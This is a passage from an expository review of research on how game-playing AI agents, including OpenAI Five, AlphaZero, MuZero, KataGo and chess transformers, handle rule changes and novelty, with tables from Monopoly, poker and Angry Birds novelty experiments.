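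The project also gave limited evidence of how older agents perform under newer rules. To chart OpenAI Five's progress, Berner and colleagues rated earlier agents in version 7.21d of the game, which did not exist when most of those agents were training. They warn that this is unfair to the earlier agents and believe it partly explains a bend in the curve at about the time of the switch to version 7.20. But the earlier agents had also trained for less time, and the chart does not separate the effect of the newer rules from the effect of less training.

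### Who adapted to the patches

OpenAI Five beat the world champions eight days after a change of version, but people did most of the adapting that an open world demands of an agent. In DARPA's programme, Ted Senator assigned that work to the machine. OpenAI's engineers knew about each new version before the agent played it. They worked out what had changed, wrote software to describe the new items to the network, decided which weights to keep and chose how fast to introduce the new rules.

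The training algorithm then did the rest, which took a huge amount of experience. According to OpenAI, the agent played an average of 250 years of Dota 2 a day, so eight days of training equal about 2,000 years of practice. Senator's standard ruled out retraining on a large data set, and surgery is retraining by engineers who know about the change in advance.

The engineers did not write any new tactics, however. They enabled the agent to perceive a new item, and it learned by self-play when to use the item and how to fight against it. The learning system did adapt, in that its policy changed in response to new rules. But that system included the training algorithm, thousands of processors and a team of engineers as well as the network, and only the network, with fixed parameters, played against people. Berner and colleagues stopped training it on 22 April 2019. OpenAI had by then announced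 its retirement from competition, so the public never saw how the finished agent would cope with Valve's later patches.

### StarCraft agents on unseen maps

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) ran the test that DeepMind skipped. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on one map, Abyssal Reef, and then tried it on two others without further training. The agent played only Zerg against Zerg, and in this test neither side faced the fog of war. The table gives its win rates against a hand-written opponent that builds Roaches, a basic ground unit, and against four levels of the game's built-in AI.

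| Opponent | Abyssal Reef (training map) | Darkness Sanctuary | Acid Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted Roaches | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Hard | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| Harder | 87% | 77% | 82% |
| Very Hard | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| Elite | 31% | 22% | 30% |

The agent won an average of 68% of its games against the five opponents on the map it knew, 62% on Darkness Sanctuary and 65% on Acid Plant. The margins of error for individual opponents range from 2 to 11 points, so most of the differences on Acid Plant could be due to chance. The drops in win rate on Darkness Sanctuary look more substantial. On that map, the game randomly picks two of four possible starting positions.

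The agent held up well mainly because its designers had anticipated new maps and kept the details of the map away from the parts that learned. Hand-written code found free sites for new bases and managed the workers. One neural network decided what to build and received no information about the map. Another decided where to send the army, and it applied the same small filters to every part of the map, so a cluster of enemies would have a similar effect wherever it appeared. The agent was also far weaker than AlphaStar, so its results are little evidence of how AlphaStar would have done.

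Lee and colleagues also trained their agent with the whole map visible, then turned on the fog of war in a separate test on Abyssal Reef. A scouting module built for this purpose estimated what the agent could no longer see. The agent's average win rate against the four levels of built-in AI rose from 65% to 75%. The fog probably hurt the built-in AI more than it hurt the agent, since hiding information is unlikely to have made the agent play better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the built-in AI depends more heavily on exact information.

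*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes StarWM, a language model trained to predict what a player will see in five seconds from what the player sees now and the actions the player intends to take. Its training examples came from games between two Terran players on a single map, Flat64, in which a scripted agent faced the built-in AI at either the Harder or VeryHard level. The researchers then tested its predictions, without retraining it, on five games with a new map, Flat128, and a new, easier level of the built-in AI.

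They compared StarWM with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. The figures below are errors, so lower is better. The first two rows give errors relative to the amounts of minerals and gas. The last two measure how far the predicted positions are from the real ones, with a penalty for units that the model omits or wrongly adds.

| What is predicted | StarWM, Flat64 | No change, Flat64 | StarWM, Flat128 | No change, Flat128 |
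|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Gas | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Progress of construction and production (percentage points) | 0.43 | 24.81 | 0.35 | 26.16 |
| Positions of the player's own units and buildings | 3.46 | 8.37 | 2.55 | 5.29 |
| Positions of the enemy's units and buildings | 18.09 | 16.13 | 22.02 | 18.23 |

On the new map, StarWM still predicted the player's own side much better than the no-change forecast did. It predicted the enemy's positions worse than that forecast, by 12% on the familiar map and 21% on the new one. Because of the fog of war, the player's current view is often consistent with several possible enemy positions.

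The good results concern things that work the same way on both maps. A building costs the same and takes as long to finish on Flat128 as on Flat64, so a model that has learned these values can use them on either map. But if a patch raised a building's price, StarWM would presumably keep predicting the old one, because its input would not include the new one.

### A missing experiment

The most direct test of a StarCraft agent would be to change a rule or a unit's properties without warning. A brief literature search found no published experiment that did this to a trained agent in the full game, though a longer search might find one. The search did find experiments on other games, such as Peng and colleagues' study of changes to Monopoly. Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaStar's ability to generalise beyond its training as "unverified".

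The nearest example comes from a small training exercise in StarCraft II. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports on agents that learned to collect minerals with two soldiers and then had to control five without further training. The best of the agents designed to reason about relations between objects did better than the others, but results varied between training runs, and the researchers concluded that the question needed more work. The test changed the scenario but not the rules, since each soldier worked as before.

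An experiment on the full game would need a carefully chosen opponent. Suppose the experimenter halves the damage of a common unit and lets two copies of the same agent play each other. Both will misjudge the unit equally, so each will still win about half its games, however badly they play. Berner and colleagues note the same feature of their ratings, which compare agents that all have to play in the new environment. The fog-of-war test shows that a change can raise an agent's win rate if it harms the opponent more. A better opponent would be an agent trained from the start under the new rules, as Rerun was. The performance gap between the two agents would show how much the change had hurt the old agent, and further games with learning switched on would show how quickly it could recover.

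## Changed rules in chess and Go

Most chess and Go programs, unlike AlphaStar, contain a list of the game's rules, because they need exact rules to look ahead. When a rule changes, an engineer can edit the list quickly, but the program will still evaluate positions as if the old rules applied.

### Where programs keep the rules

Silver and colleagues describe how a traditional chess program works, using the 2016 version of Stockfish as an example. It scores positions with features that people designed, such as king safety. It also looks up good early moves in an opening book and the best late moves in an endgame table, which covers every position with six pieces or fewer and some with seven.

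A rule change could make one of these stores unreliable without affecting the other much. If castling became illegal, much of the opening book would be useless, but the endgame table would still be right because players can hardly ever castle by then. If stalemate, in which a player who is not in check has no legal move, became a win instead of a draw, most of the opening book would remain useful, but the endgame table would list some won positions as draws.

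AlphaZero has no opening book or endgame table. Its search relies on a simulator of the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise and score finished games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Its network learns move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the game's outcome from self-play under those rules.

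The rules also shape the inputs and outputs of AlphaZero's network. In chess, four inputs indicate whether each player may still castle on each side. The outputs cover 73 types of move from each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 moves, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. The 73 types include diagonal moves, so they could represent Ted Senator's rook that moves like a bishop, but they don't include a jump of three squares forward and one to the side.

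A training method can itself depend on an assumption about the rules. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training examples from one, which works because Go's rules are the same in every direction. Silver and colleagues dropped this step for AlphaZero because chess pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. If a new rule of Go treated one edge of the board differently, AlphaGo Zero's method would produce false examples.

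### Chess without castling

When castling, a player moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts that rook on the king's other side, usually to get the king to safety early in the game. Suppose a tournament bans castling and the organisers enter a copy of AlphaZero trained only on ordinary chess.

If engineers update the simulator, the search no longer considers castling for either player. For example, if the network gives castling a probability of 60% and two other moves 30% and 10%, the program sets castling to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. Every move it plays is legal, but *v* still predicts the result of ordinary chess. It will probably overestimate a player's chances when their king is stuck in the middle of the board.

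The error may be smaller than it sounds. The network's inputs indicate that neither player may castle, and its training included such positions, because players of ordinary chess lose the right to castle once they move their king. But its training did not include positions where castling is ruled out on the first move, with every piece still on its starting square.

Search can correct some of the remaining error. Suppose the network forecasts +0.10 for a move that leaves White's king in the centre and +0.05 for a quieter one. The search examines the first move and finds that a quarter of the continuations end in checkmate against White, which counts as −1. AlphaZero averages the results:

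0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.175

The quieter move now looks better. But if Black's attack takes 30 moves to succeed and the search stops well before that, the misleading forecast of +0.10 remains.

If nobody updates the simulator, the program plans to castle, and the tournament software rejects the move when it eventually tries. It also assumes that its opponent can castle, so it may pass up a winning attack on a king that has no way to escape. More training would only make AlphaZero better at the old game, because its training games take place inside the simulator.

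### MuZero's learned model

Schrittwieser and colleagues' own program, MuZero, replaces the simulator inside the search with a model that it learns from games. The model consists of three functions, all neural networks:

*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The function *h* turns the observations so far into an internal state *s*⁰, a set of numbers. Given an internal state and a possible move *a*ᵏ, *g* produces the next internal state and any immediate reward *r*ᵏ. Then *f* produces move probabilities and a forecast, as AlphaZero's network does. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of real games. The internal states do not have to correspond to boards, as long as they lead to good predictions.

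MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It still gets some help with the rules, since it is given a list of the legal moves in the current position. For later moves in its search, it relies on having learned that some moves never occur.

After a ban on castling, MuZero would therefore behave partly like each of the two versions of AlphaZero. The list of legal moves would no longer include castling, so MuZero would never attempt it. But its search would still include castling on later moves, for both players, because its model learned from games in which players castled.

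An engineer can't delete castling from *g*, MuZero's learned dynamics function. MuZero has to learn about the ban from new games, which its training method allows, but the old games would interfere. For board games, the training program draws its examples from the most recent million games, so after 100,000 games under the new rule, nine-tenths of the stored games would still be ordinary chess. Engineers who knew about the change could delete the stored games, while a system that kept training without any adjustment for the change would learn from games played under both sets of rules.

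Some rule changes would need a different model. The function *g* gives only one next state for each move, so it cannot properly represent a version of chess in which players roll a die to see how far a rook may go. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games with chance to future work.

### Nine new versions of chess

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero to find out how chess would play under different rules. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had publicly promoted chess without castling. The team chose nine small rule changes and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each, using the same settings. Each trained model then played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move.

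The table gives White's average score in the faster games, counting a draw as half a win, and the estimated value of a knight and a rook in pawns.

| Version | Change | White's score | Knight | Rook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 |
| No-castling | Nobody may castle | 53.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 |
| No-castling (10) | Nobody may castle in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 3.14 | 5.37 |
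| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 2.95 | 5.36 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 2.95 | 4.76 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 2.25 | 3.58 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 2.72 | 4.69 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may move back one square | 51.1% | 2.65 | 4.67 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may move sideways one square | 52.8% | 1.80 | 2.99 |
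| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 3.10 | 5.34 |

The new models often used their new options. Pawns moved sideways in 99.6% of Pawn-sideways games, and players captured their own pieces in 52.5% of Self-capture games. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win produced the fewest draws and gave White the largest advantage. Longer thinking time led to more draws in every version, so perfect play may lead to a draw in all of them, as most experts believe it does in ordinary chess.

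A rule change can make old knowledge, such as piece values, misleading. In ordinary chess, trading a knight for two pawns loses about a pawn's worth of material (2 − 3.05 = −1.05). In Pawn-sideways chess, the same trade gains a little (2 − 1.80 = +0.20), and AlphaZero made it often. A program with an updated simulator but the old piece values would avoid it.

Rule changes can also affect how strong an opening is. The Chigorin Defence is playable but slightly inferior for Black in ordinary chess. In Pawn-sideways chess, White won every one of a small sample of games that began with it, though Tomašev and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

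They also measured how different the openings are. Let *p*(**s**) be the probability that one version's network gives to a sequence of opening moves **s**, and *q*(**s**) the probability from another version's network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of

log *p*(**s**) − log *q*(**s**)

over sequences drawn from *p*. With the No-castling network as *p* and the classical network as *q*, it comes to 13.19. The classical network thus typically considers a No-castling opening about half a million times less likely than the No-castling network does. If the sequences are 20 moves long, counting each player's moves separately, as elsewhere in the study, this means about half as likely at each move. Part of the gap is simply the probability that the classical network gives to castling itself, which an updated simulator would remove.

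Tomašev and colleagues could not formally measure how well their models played, since no other strong programs played these versions. They relied partly on Kramnik's judgement and assumed that small rule changes would leave the models about equally strong. The study is still good evidence that AlphaZero's method transfers to new rules if somebody supplies the rules and repeats the training. AlphaZero also succeeded at shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which suggests that the method transfers to larger rule differences too.

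Repeating the training takes little time for a company with enough hardware. Silver and colleagues' original chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which 5,000 specialised processors generated. But none of the models in the 2020 study had to switch from one version of the game to another, because each learned its own version from the beginning.

### KataGo's range of rules

KataGo avoids some retraining because it learned many versions of Go at once. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, randomly varied three rules during self-play:

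- how many extra points the second player gets (called komi);
- exactly which repeated positions the rules forbid;
- whether players may make a move that removes their own stones.

Some games also took place on smaller boards, down to 9 by 9. The network receives the rules as inputs, so one model can play all these versions. At the time, nearly all major Go programs modelled on AlphaZero had fixed rules and a fixed board size.

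Wu also designed parts of the network to adjust their calculations to the size of the board. Some layers average a feature over the whole board and multiply the result by (*b* − 14)/10, where *b* is the board's width. This factor is −0.5 on a 9 by 9 board and +0.5 on a 19 by 19 one.

If a tournament reduced komi from 7.5 points to 5.5, its organisers would only have to change a setting in KataGo. This works because Wu foresaw that komi might vary and prepared KataGo for it, in the way discussed earlier under domain randomisation. That preparation covers only changes to the rules, and Wang and colleagues' attacks showed that KataGo could still lose to unfamiliar play under rules it had trained on.

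On a 23 by 23 board, Wu's factor would be 0.9, a value that did not occur in the network's training. KataGo's developers don't guarantee good play on boards larger than 19 by 19, but they expect most of their networks to play well on them, and better on slightly larger boards, such as 21 by 21, than on much larger ones.

KataGo also provides a real case of an old network used under new rules. Around the start of 2021, its developers corrected their version of the Japanese rules, which had mishandled a situation called "double ko death". They warn on the KataGo rules page that networks trained under the old version may misjudge such situations even in the updated program, so users need to update both the program and the network. However, the developers expect that a network trained under the simple rule against repetition would work fine in a program that also banned one particular longer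 cycle.

In 2024 a developer known as hzyhhzy adapted KataGo to a bigger rule change, "kill-all" Go, in which Black usually starts with 17 to 20 stones and tries to keep the entire board, while White tries to make one group that Black can't capture. This required further training of an existing network and changes to the program's code. According to KataGo's list of extra networks, the new network should also work in the ordinary program, but only with komi set to 20, where the two programs encode their inputs the same way.

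### Chess programs that do not search

A program that plays without search has no way to correct its misjudgements before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play chess without search. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, and trained the transformers to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program computes the transformer's prediction for every legal move and plays the one with the highest.

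Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. They tested a much smaller model, with nine million parameters, on Chess960 (Fischer random chess), which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The smaller model's rating against other programs was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. On a single rating scale, a player 515 points below an opponent would expect to score about 5%, but the two ratings come from separate sets of games, so the comparison is rough.

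The program always received a list of legal moves, so the lower rating reflects worse choices among them. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the change was too great for their models to handle, although they tested only the smallest one.

Another of their checks suggests what would happen if a rule made new moves legal. Without the list of legal moves, the type of model they used chose a legal move in none of 1,000 opening positions and in only 10.5% of puzzles. It had learned nothing about illegal moves, so its predictions for them were arbitrary. If pawns could move sideways, the updated list would include those moves, but the model's predictions for them would be little better than random. A ban on castling would be easier to handle, because it only shortens the list.

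Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured how well a model follows the rules separately from how well it plays. Their transformer also had 270 million parameters, but it learned to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, and nothing prevented it from making illegal moves. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions because these had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in ordinary chess when pawns reach the far side of the board and become other pieces, so the positions are unfamiliar to the model but the rules are unchanged.

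| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of position | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Familiar kinds of puzzle | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
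| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The model almost always obeyed the rules, even on strange boards. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, each time moving a piece that was shielding its king from attack. The quality of its moves fell much more than its ability to follow the rules. However, the figures for agreement with Stockfish need careful interpretation, because a sensible player will often choose a different move at the start of a game, when many are about equally good.

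Full games avoid this problem. The model played 500 games of each version against five weakened settings of Stockfish, or of a related program that supports more variants. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture all of them to win. This new way to win makes Horde a genuine rule change. The relative ratings below are centred on zero in each tournament. Lichess is a public chess server.

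| Game | Place among six players | Relative rating | Lichess rating | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3rd | +88 | 1550 | 99.92% |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 1571 | 99.36% |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 1178 | 95.96% |

The model did clearly worse against Stockfish at Chess960 than at ordinary chess, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. On Lichess, where the model's opponents included people, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. This could also help explain the large drop that Ruoss and colleagues found, since their model played other programs.

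In Horde, the model won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black, according to the table of results. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, but this appears to be the total for both colours.) It did better with Black's new goal than with White's unusual army. Its input did not include the new goal, but capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too.

### Programs that read the rules first

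In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unknown game shortly before it has to play. Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University began running competitions of this kind in 2005. The organisers wrote each game's rules in a logical language called the Game Description Language. Each program usually had a few minutes to study the rules, and its programmers could not adjust it to the game.

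The language covers the same things as AlphaZero's simulator, with separate statements for the legal moves, the position that follows each move, the end of the game and the players' scores. To ban castling, the organisers would leave out the statements that allow it, and a program that read the description would never find out that castling had existed.

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 and 2008. It used Monte Carlo tree search and judged positions largely by simulating games to the end, often with nearly random moves. It made these judgements after reading the rules, so they could not be out of date, but they were crude. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than the best conventional ones.

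General game playing shows that a program can handle a game its designers did not foresee if it receives a complete and correct description. The original version of the language used for these descriptions could describe only games without chance or hidden information, so it could not describe StarCraft.

### Three ways to change a rule

A test of changed rules can mean very different things depending on what the agent and its engineers receive:

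- **Announced without retraining:** They receive the new rules but have no time for further training.
- **Announced with retraining:** They receive the new rules and can train before playing.
- **Without notice:** The game changes and nobody tells the agent or its engineers.

Here is how a ban on castling would probably affect the programs in each case.

| Program | Announced without retraining | Announced with retraining | Without notice |
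|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Legal moves, chosen with old judgements | Strong play by a new network | Plans to castle and tries to |
| MuZero | Legal moves, but plans that include castling | Learns the change from new games | Legal moves if the game still lists them, but plans that include castling |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Legal moves, chosen with old judgements | Needs new examples from a program that knows the rule | Tries to castle unless its list of legal moves changes |
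| General game player | Plays much as it would play any new game | Has little to retrain | Plans to castle and tries to |

People can manage the first case. In December 2019, Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first match without castling between grandmasters, after whole careers of ordinary chess. Tomašev and colleagues' models and OpenAI Five's updates are examples of the second case.

Kejriwal and Thomas's claim about "unanticipated" novelty concerns the third case. Their contrast between StarCraft and games with prescribed rules looks doubtful when changes are announced, because prescribed rules make it easier to tell a program what has changed. For example, engineers can delete castling from AlphaZero's simulator but have nothing similar to edit for AlphaStar. Prescribed rules offer this advantage only when the change is announced.

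How soon an agent could notice a change also depends on which rule changed. If an opponent moves a pawn sideways, the move immediately contradicts the rules in AlphaZero's simulator. A ban on castling may not become clear until the agent tries to castle, because an opponent who doesn't castle may just have other plans. In either case, AlphaZero has no way to correct its simulator, because training changes only its network.

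## Experiments that change a game without warning

A surprise ban on castling would directly test Kejriwal and Thomas's claim about chess. Most researchers who change a game without notice have used other games, including Monopoly, poker, Angry Birds and Atari video games. They compare an agent's results before and after the change, but a fall can have several causes, and steady results do not always mean that the agent coped.

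### GNOME's tournaments

Kejriwal and Thomas designed GNOME, their Monopoly simulator, for tests in which an agent's developers know neither what will change nor when. A test has these steps:

1. An outside team develops an agent for ordinary Monopoly and hands it over.
2. The experimenters seat it with three opponents that follow fixed, hand-written strategies and do not adapt.
3. The four play a tournament, which is a long series of games. The first games follow the ordinary rules and give the agent's normal level. Their number varies slightly between tournaments, and the developers do not know it.
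4. The experimenters then introduce a change and keep it in every remaining game.
5. The agent sends a signal when it is confident that something has changed.
6. The experimenters run several tournaments for each change, because Monopoly involves so much luck.

The main measure is the win ratio, the share of games the agent wins. Kejriwal and Thomas compare the ratio before the change with the average after it. They also record the ratio near the end of the tournament, since an agent may need a few games to notice the change and adjust. The agent has to adjust while playing and is not allowed to stop to retrain.

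A change can vary from game to game. For example, the experimenters may randomly choose three, four or five dice at the start of each game. The range and the probability of each number stay the same until the tournament ends, so the agent has to learn to play with an uncertain number of dice.

In a hypothetical tournament of 40 games, the first ten are ordinary, and the game changes without warning in game 11. One number would not be enough to describe how an agent handles the change.

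| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in games 1–10 (ordinary) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wins in games 11–20 (changed) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wins in games 21–30 (changed) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Wins in games 31–40 (changed) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Win ratio before the change | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Win ratio after the change | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| Win ratio in the last ten games | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Signals a change in | game 12 | game 13 | game 30 |

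All three agents play worse at first. Agent A detects the change almost immediately but never learns to deal with it. Agent B detects it and recovers. Agent C takes longer but ends up playing as well as B, and its signal suggests the delay occurred because it did not detect the change until game 30.

Real results would be much noisier. An agent whose true chance of winning stayed at 60% would still win three or fewer games out of ten about one time in 18. Averaging each block of ten games over 100 such tournaments reduces the standard error of its win ratio from about 15 percentage points to 1.5.

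### Keeping the change secret

Kejriwal and Thomas use about 45 to 50 novelties in their evaluations. These cover changes of attribute, class and representation, and range from easy to difficult. The software that generates them is secret, though teams can practise with a public version that produces other examples.

In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, a team could build agents or test environments but not both, according to an article in The Conversation by one of GNOME's developers. The article's example of an unexpected change is a wealth tax in Monopoly, which players pay when they pass Go instead of collecting $200. A person would learn to keep some cash ready, while an agent that spends everything on property might learn this too late.

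Even when a change to the game is kept secret, it may alter the data that the simulator sends, and an agent could watch for unfamiliar data instead of working out how the game has changed. Kejriwal and Thomas rely on the teams' good faith to avoid this shortcut. They expect agents to use only their earlier model of the game and what a player could observe, including the other players' actions.

They also hold a trial period before the formal evaluation to check that each agent runs without crashing. An agent written for eight property colours might stop working when it receives a ninth, even if its strategy would have been good. Counting the lost games as a failure to adapt would mistake a programming error for poor play.

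### Games that never end

At the NeurIPS demonstration, visitors chose four ready-made agents and one change to the game, then watched the result. The agents were a simple program that never traded or built houses, two programs with better hand-written strategies, and one trained with reinforcement learning to make some decisions, such as whether to buy a property. None of them could adapt during play, so the demonstration showed how changes affect fixed strategies.

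One option stretched each of the two tax squares over five consecutive squares, so a player could pay the tax several times in one lap. Another gave every coloured property outside one group the same colour. If Boardwalk and Park Place stayed blue, the other 20 coloured properties turned green. A player then needed all 20 before building on any of them, so the blue pair was the only realistic chance of a monopoly.

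In most runs of this version, different players bought Boardwalk and Park Place. Each tried to get the other property, but neither would sell because the pair was so valuable. All the players kept collecting $200 a lap, and without expensive buildings the rents were too low to bankrupt them, so the game tended to go on forever. Games with extra dice or longer tax squares finished within 200 to 500 laps per player.

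The agents' reluctance to sell is sensible in ordinary Monopoly, where a player has other ways to win, but here it produced a stalemate. The win ratio then depends on how the experimenter scores a game without a winner. An experimenter could call it a draw, or stop after 500 laps and declare the richest player the winner, and these rules might rank the same agents differently.

An agent's performance depends on its opponents even when the game doesn't change. Kejriwal and Thomas found that the better of their two hand-written strategies could do worse on average when a second copy of it was playing. The opponents therefore have to stay the same throughout a tournament, or a new opponent could cause a drop in performance that looks like the effect of the new rule.

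### Fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested strategies that could not be updated after a change, to find out how well they hold up and how disruptive each change is.

Their first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets *R* points if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The ordinary values were *R* = 6, *P* = 1, *T* = 10 and *S* = 0, so a player always scores more in a single round by defecting, although both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds per pair, first with these values and then with 20 altered sets.

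Let *A*⁻(*i*, *m*) be the score of strategy *i* against strategy *m* before any change, and *A*ⱼ⁺(*i*, *m*) its score under change *j*. With *n* strategies, the robustness of strategy *i* under change *j* is

*r*ᵢ(*j*) = [1 / (*n* − 1)] · Σ_{*m* ≠ *i*} *A*ⱼ⁺(*i*, *m*)

and the global impact of change *j* is

Impact(*j*) = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] · Σ_{*i* ≠ *m*} |*A*ⱼ⁺(*i*, *m*) − *A*⁻(*i*, *m*)|

The impact formula compares scores before and after the change, while the robustness formula omits *A*⁻ and gives only the average score after the change. A strategy that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 therefore gets a higher robustness value than one that stays at 0.50. To measure the drop, one would have to subtract the strategy's average score before the change. Kejriwal and colleagues use the earlier scores in a separate significance test, and also look at how widely each strategy's values vary across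 the changes.

In that test, 27 of the 30 strategies scored differently from before at the 99% confidence level, and one more did at 95%. However, a significant difference can be an improvement. The two scores in each pairing add up to 1, so the average over all strategies is 0.5 before and after every change, and any losses are matched by equal total gains for other strategies.

In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 12 points between them and two defectors earn 2, so the game is not zero-sum in points. It becomes zero-sum only because the researchers score it by win ratio, the share of games each player wins, by which both of these rounds are ties.

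This scoring has a large effect on the results because players who make the same choice get the same payoff, whatever *R* and *P* are. A round can have a winner only if one player cooperates and the other defects, and the winner depends on whether *T* or *S* is larger. The 20 changes therefore fall into three groups.

| After the change | Changes, by number | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|
| *T* is larger than *S*, as before | 1–4, 13, 16, 19 | Minimal for 1, 2 and 3 |
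| *T* equals *S* | 9–12, 17, 18 | Moderate for 10, 11, 17 and 18 |
| *S* is larger than *T* | 5–8, 14, 15, 20 | High for all seven |

Most of these strategies ignore the payoffs. For those that do, the 20 changes have roughly three effects: they keep the same winners, turn every round into a tie, or swap winners and losers. This grouping agrees with Kejriwal and colleagues' description of every change whose impact they call minimal, moderate or high.

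This also helps explain which strategies looked robust. "Cooperator", which always cooperates, and "Defector", which never does, both had values from about 0.35 to 0.65, as one would expect if swapping winners and losers turned a score of 0.65 into 0.35 and vice versa. The values of "Tit for Tat", which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, hardly varied. Because it copies, the rounds in which it alone cooperates can outnumber those in which it alone defects by at most one. Its share of wins therefore stays close to half under any payoffs, even if the strategy is a poor choice for the new game. Kejriwal and colleagues instead present this stability as the reliability of a more sophisticated strategy.

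### Poker with new rules

The same study put ten fixed strategies through heads-up Texas hold 'em, a form of poker for two. Each pair played 1,000 hands under each set of rules, and the score was a player's share of the money at the end. The five rule changes were to:

- swap the players' hands before they show them;
- shuffle the ranking of hands, so that a single high card might beat a full house;
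- shuffle the ranking of cards, so that a five might beat an ace;
- remove all cards below ten;
- restrict the players' options in certain betting rounds, for instance to betting everything or giving up.

Swapping hands had the largest impact, about 0.09, which means that each player's share of the money moved by about nine percentage points in an average pairing. Restricting players to betting everything or giving up had an impact of about 0.07, and the other three changes had much less.

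Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that the strategies were more resilient to the smaller disruptions. Alternatively, both players may have misjudged their cards equally. If a five beats an ace and neither player knows it, both will bet too much on aces, and their mistakes will partly cancel out.

A player that chose its actions at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues reason that a rule change cannot easily disrupt a strategy with no pattern. But the random player was already doing well under the ordinary rules, where one of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24% of the money against it. Since the robustness formula measures performance after the change, the random player's high score may mostly reflect that earlier success.

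### A competition with altered Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered behind block structures. *Science Birds Novelty* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues) describes a version that lets experimenters alter the game, and a 2021 competition in which agents from six teams played it.

Each trial began with up to ten ordinary levels, followed by 40 with a change. The teams knew neither number. There were ten trials for each of six changes and ten without any change, about 3,500 games per agent. An agent could learn during a trial, but the organisers reset it before the next one. The changes were:

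- an egg-shaped object that cost 10,000 points if a bird hit it;
- a new bird that slid along the ground;
- red pigs;
- a stronger launch for red birds;
- an upside-down game;
- a different colour scheme.

After every game, the agent gave a probability that the change had arrived, and anything above 0.5 counted as a detection. A trial counted as correct only if the agent raised no false alarm and then detected the change at some point. The detection score was

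share of correct trials × (*M* − *g*)

where *g* is the average number of changed games the agent needed and *M* is the number it would need if it detected the change only in the last game of a trial. Quick detection therefore earned more than slow detection. The organisers measured the response to the change separately, by adding up the points from all the changed levels that an agent solved.

| Agent | Correct trials | Changed games needed | Detection score | Points (millions) |
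|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 24.5 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
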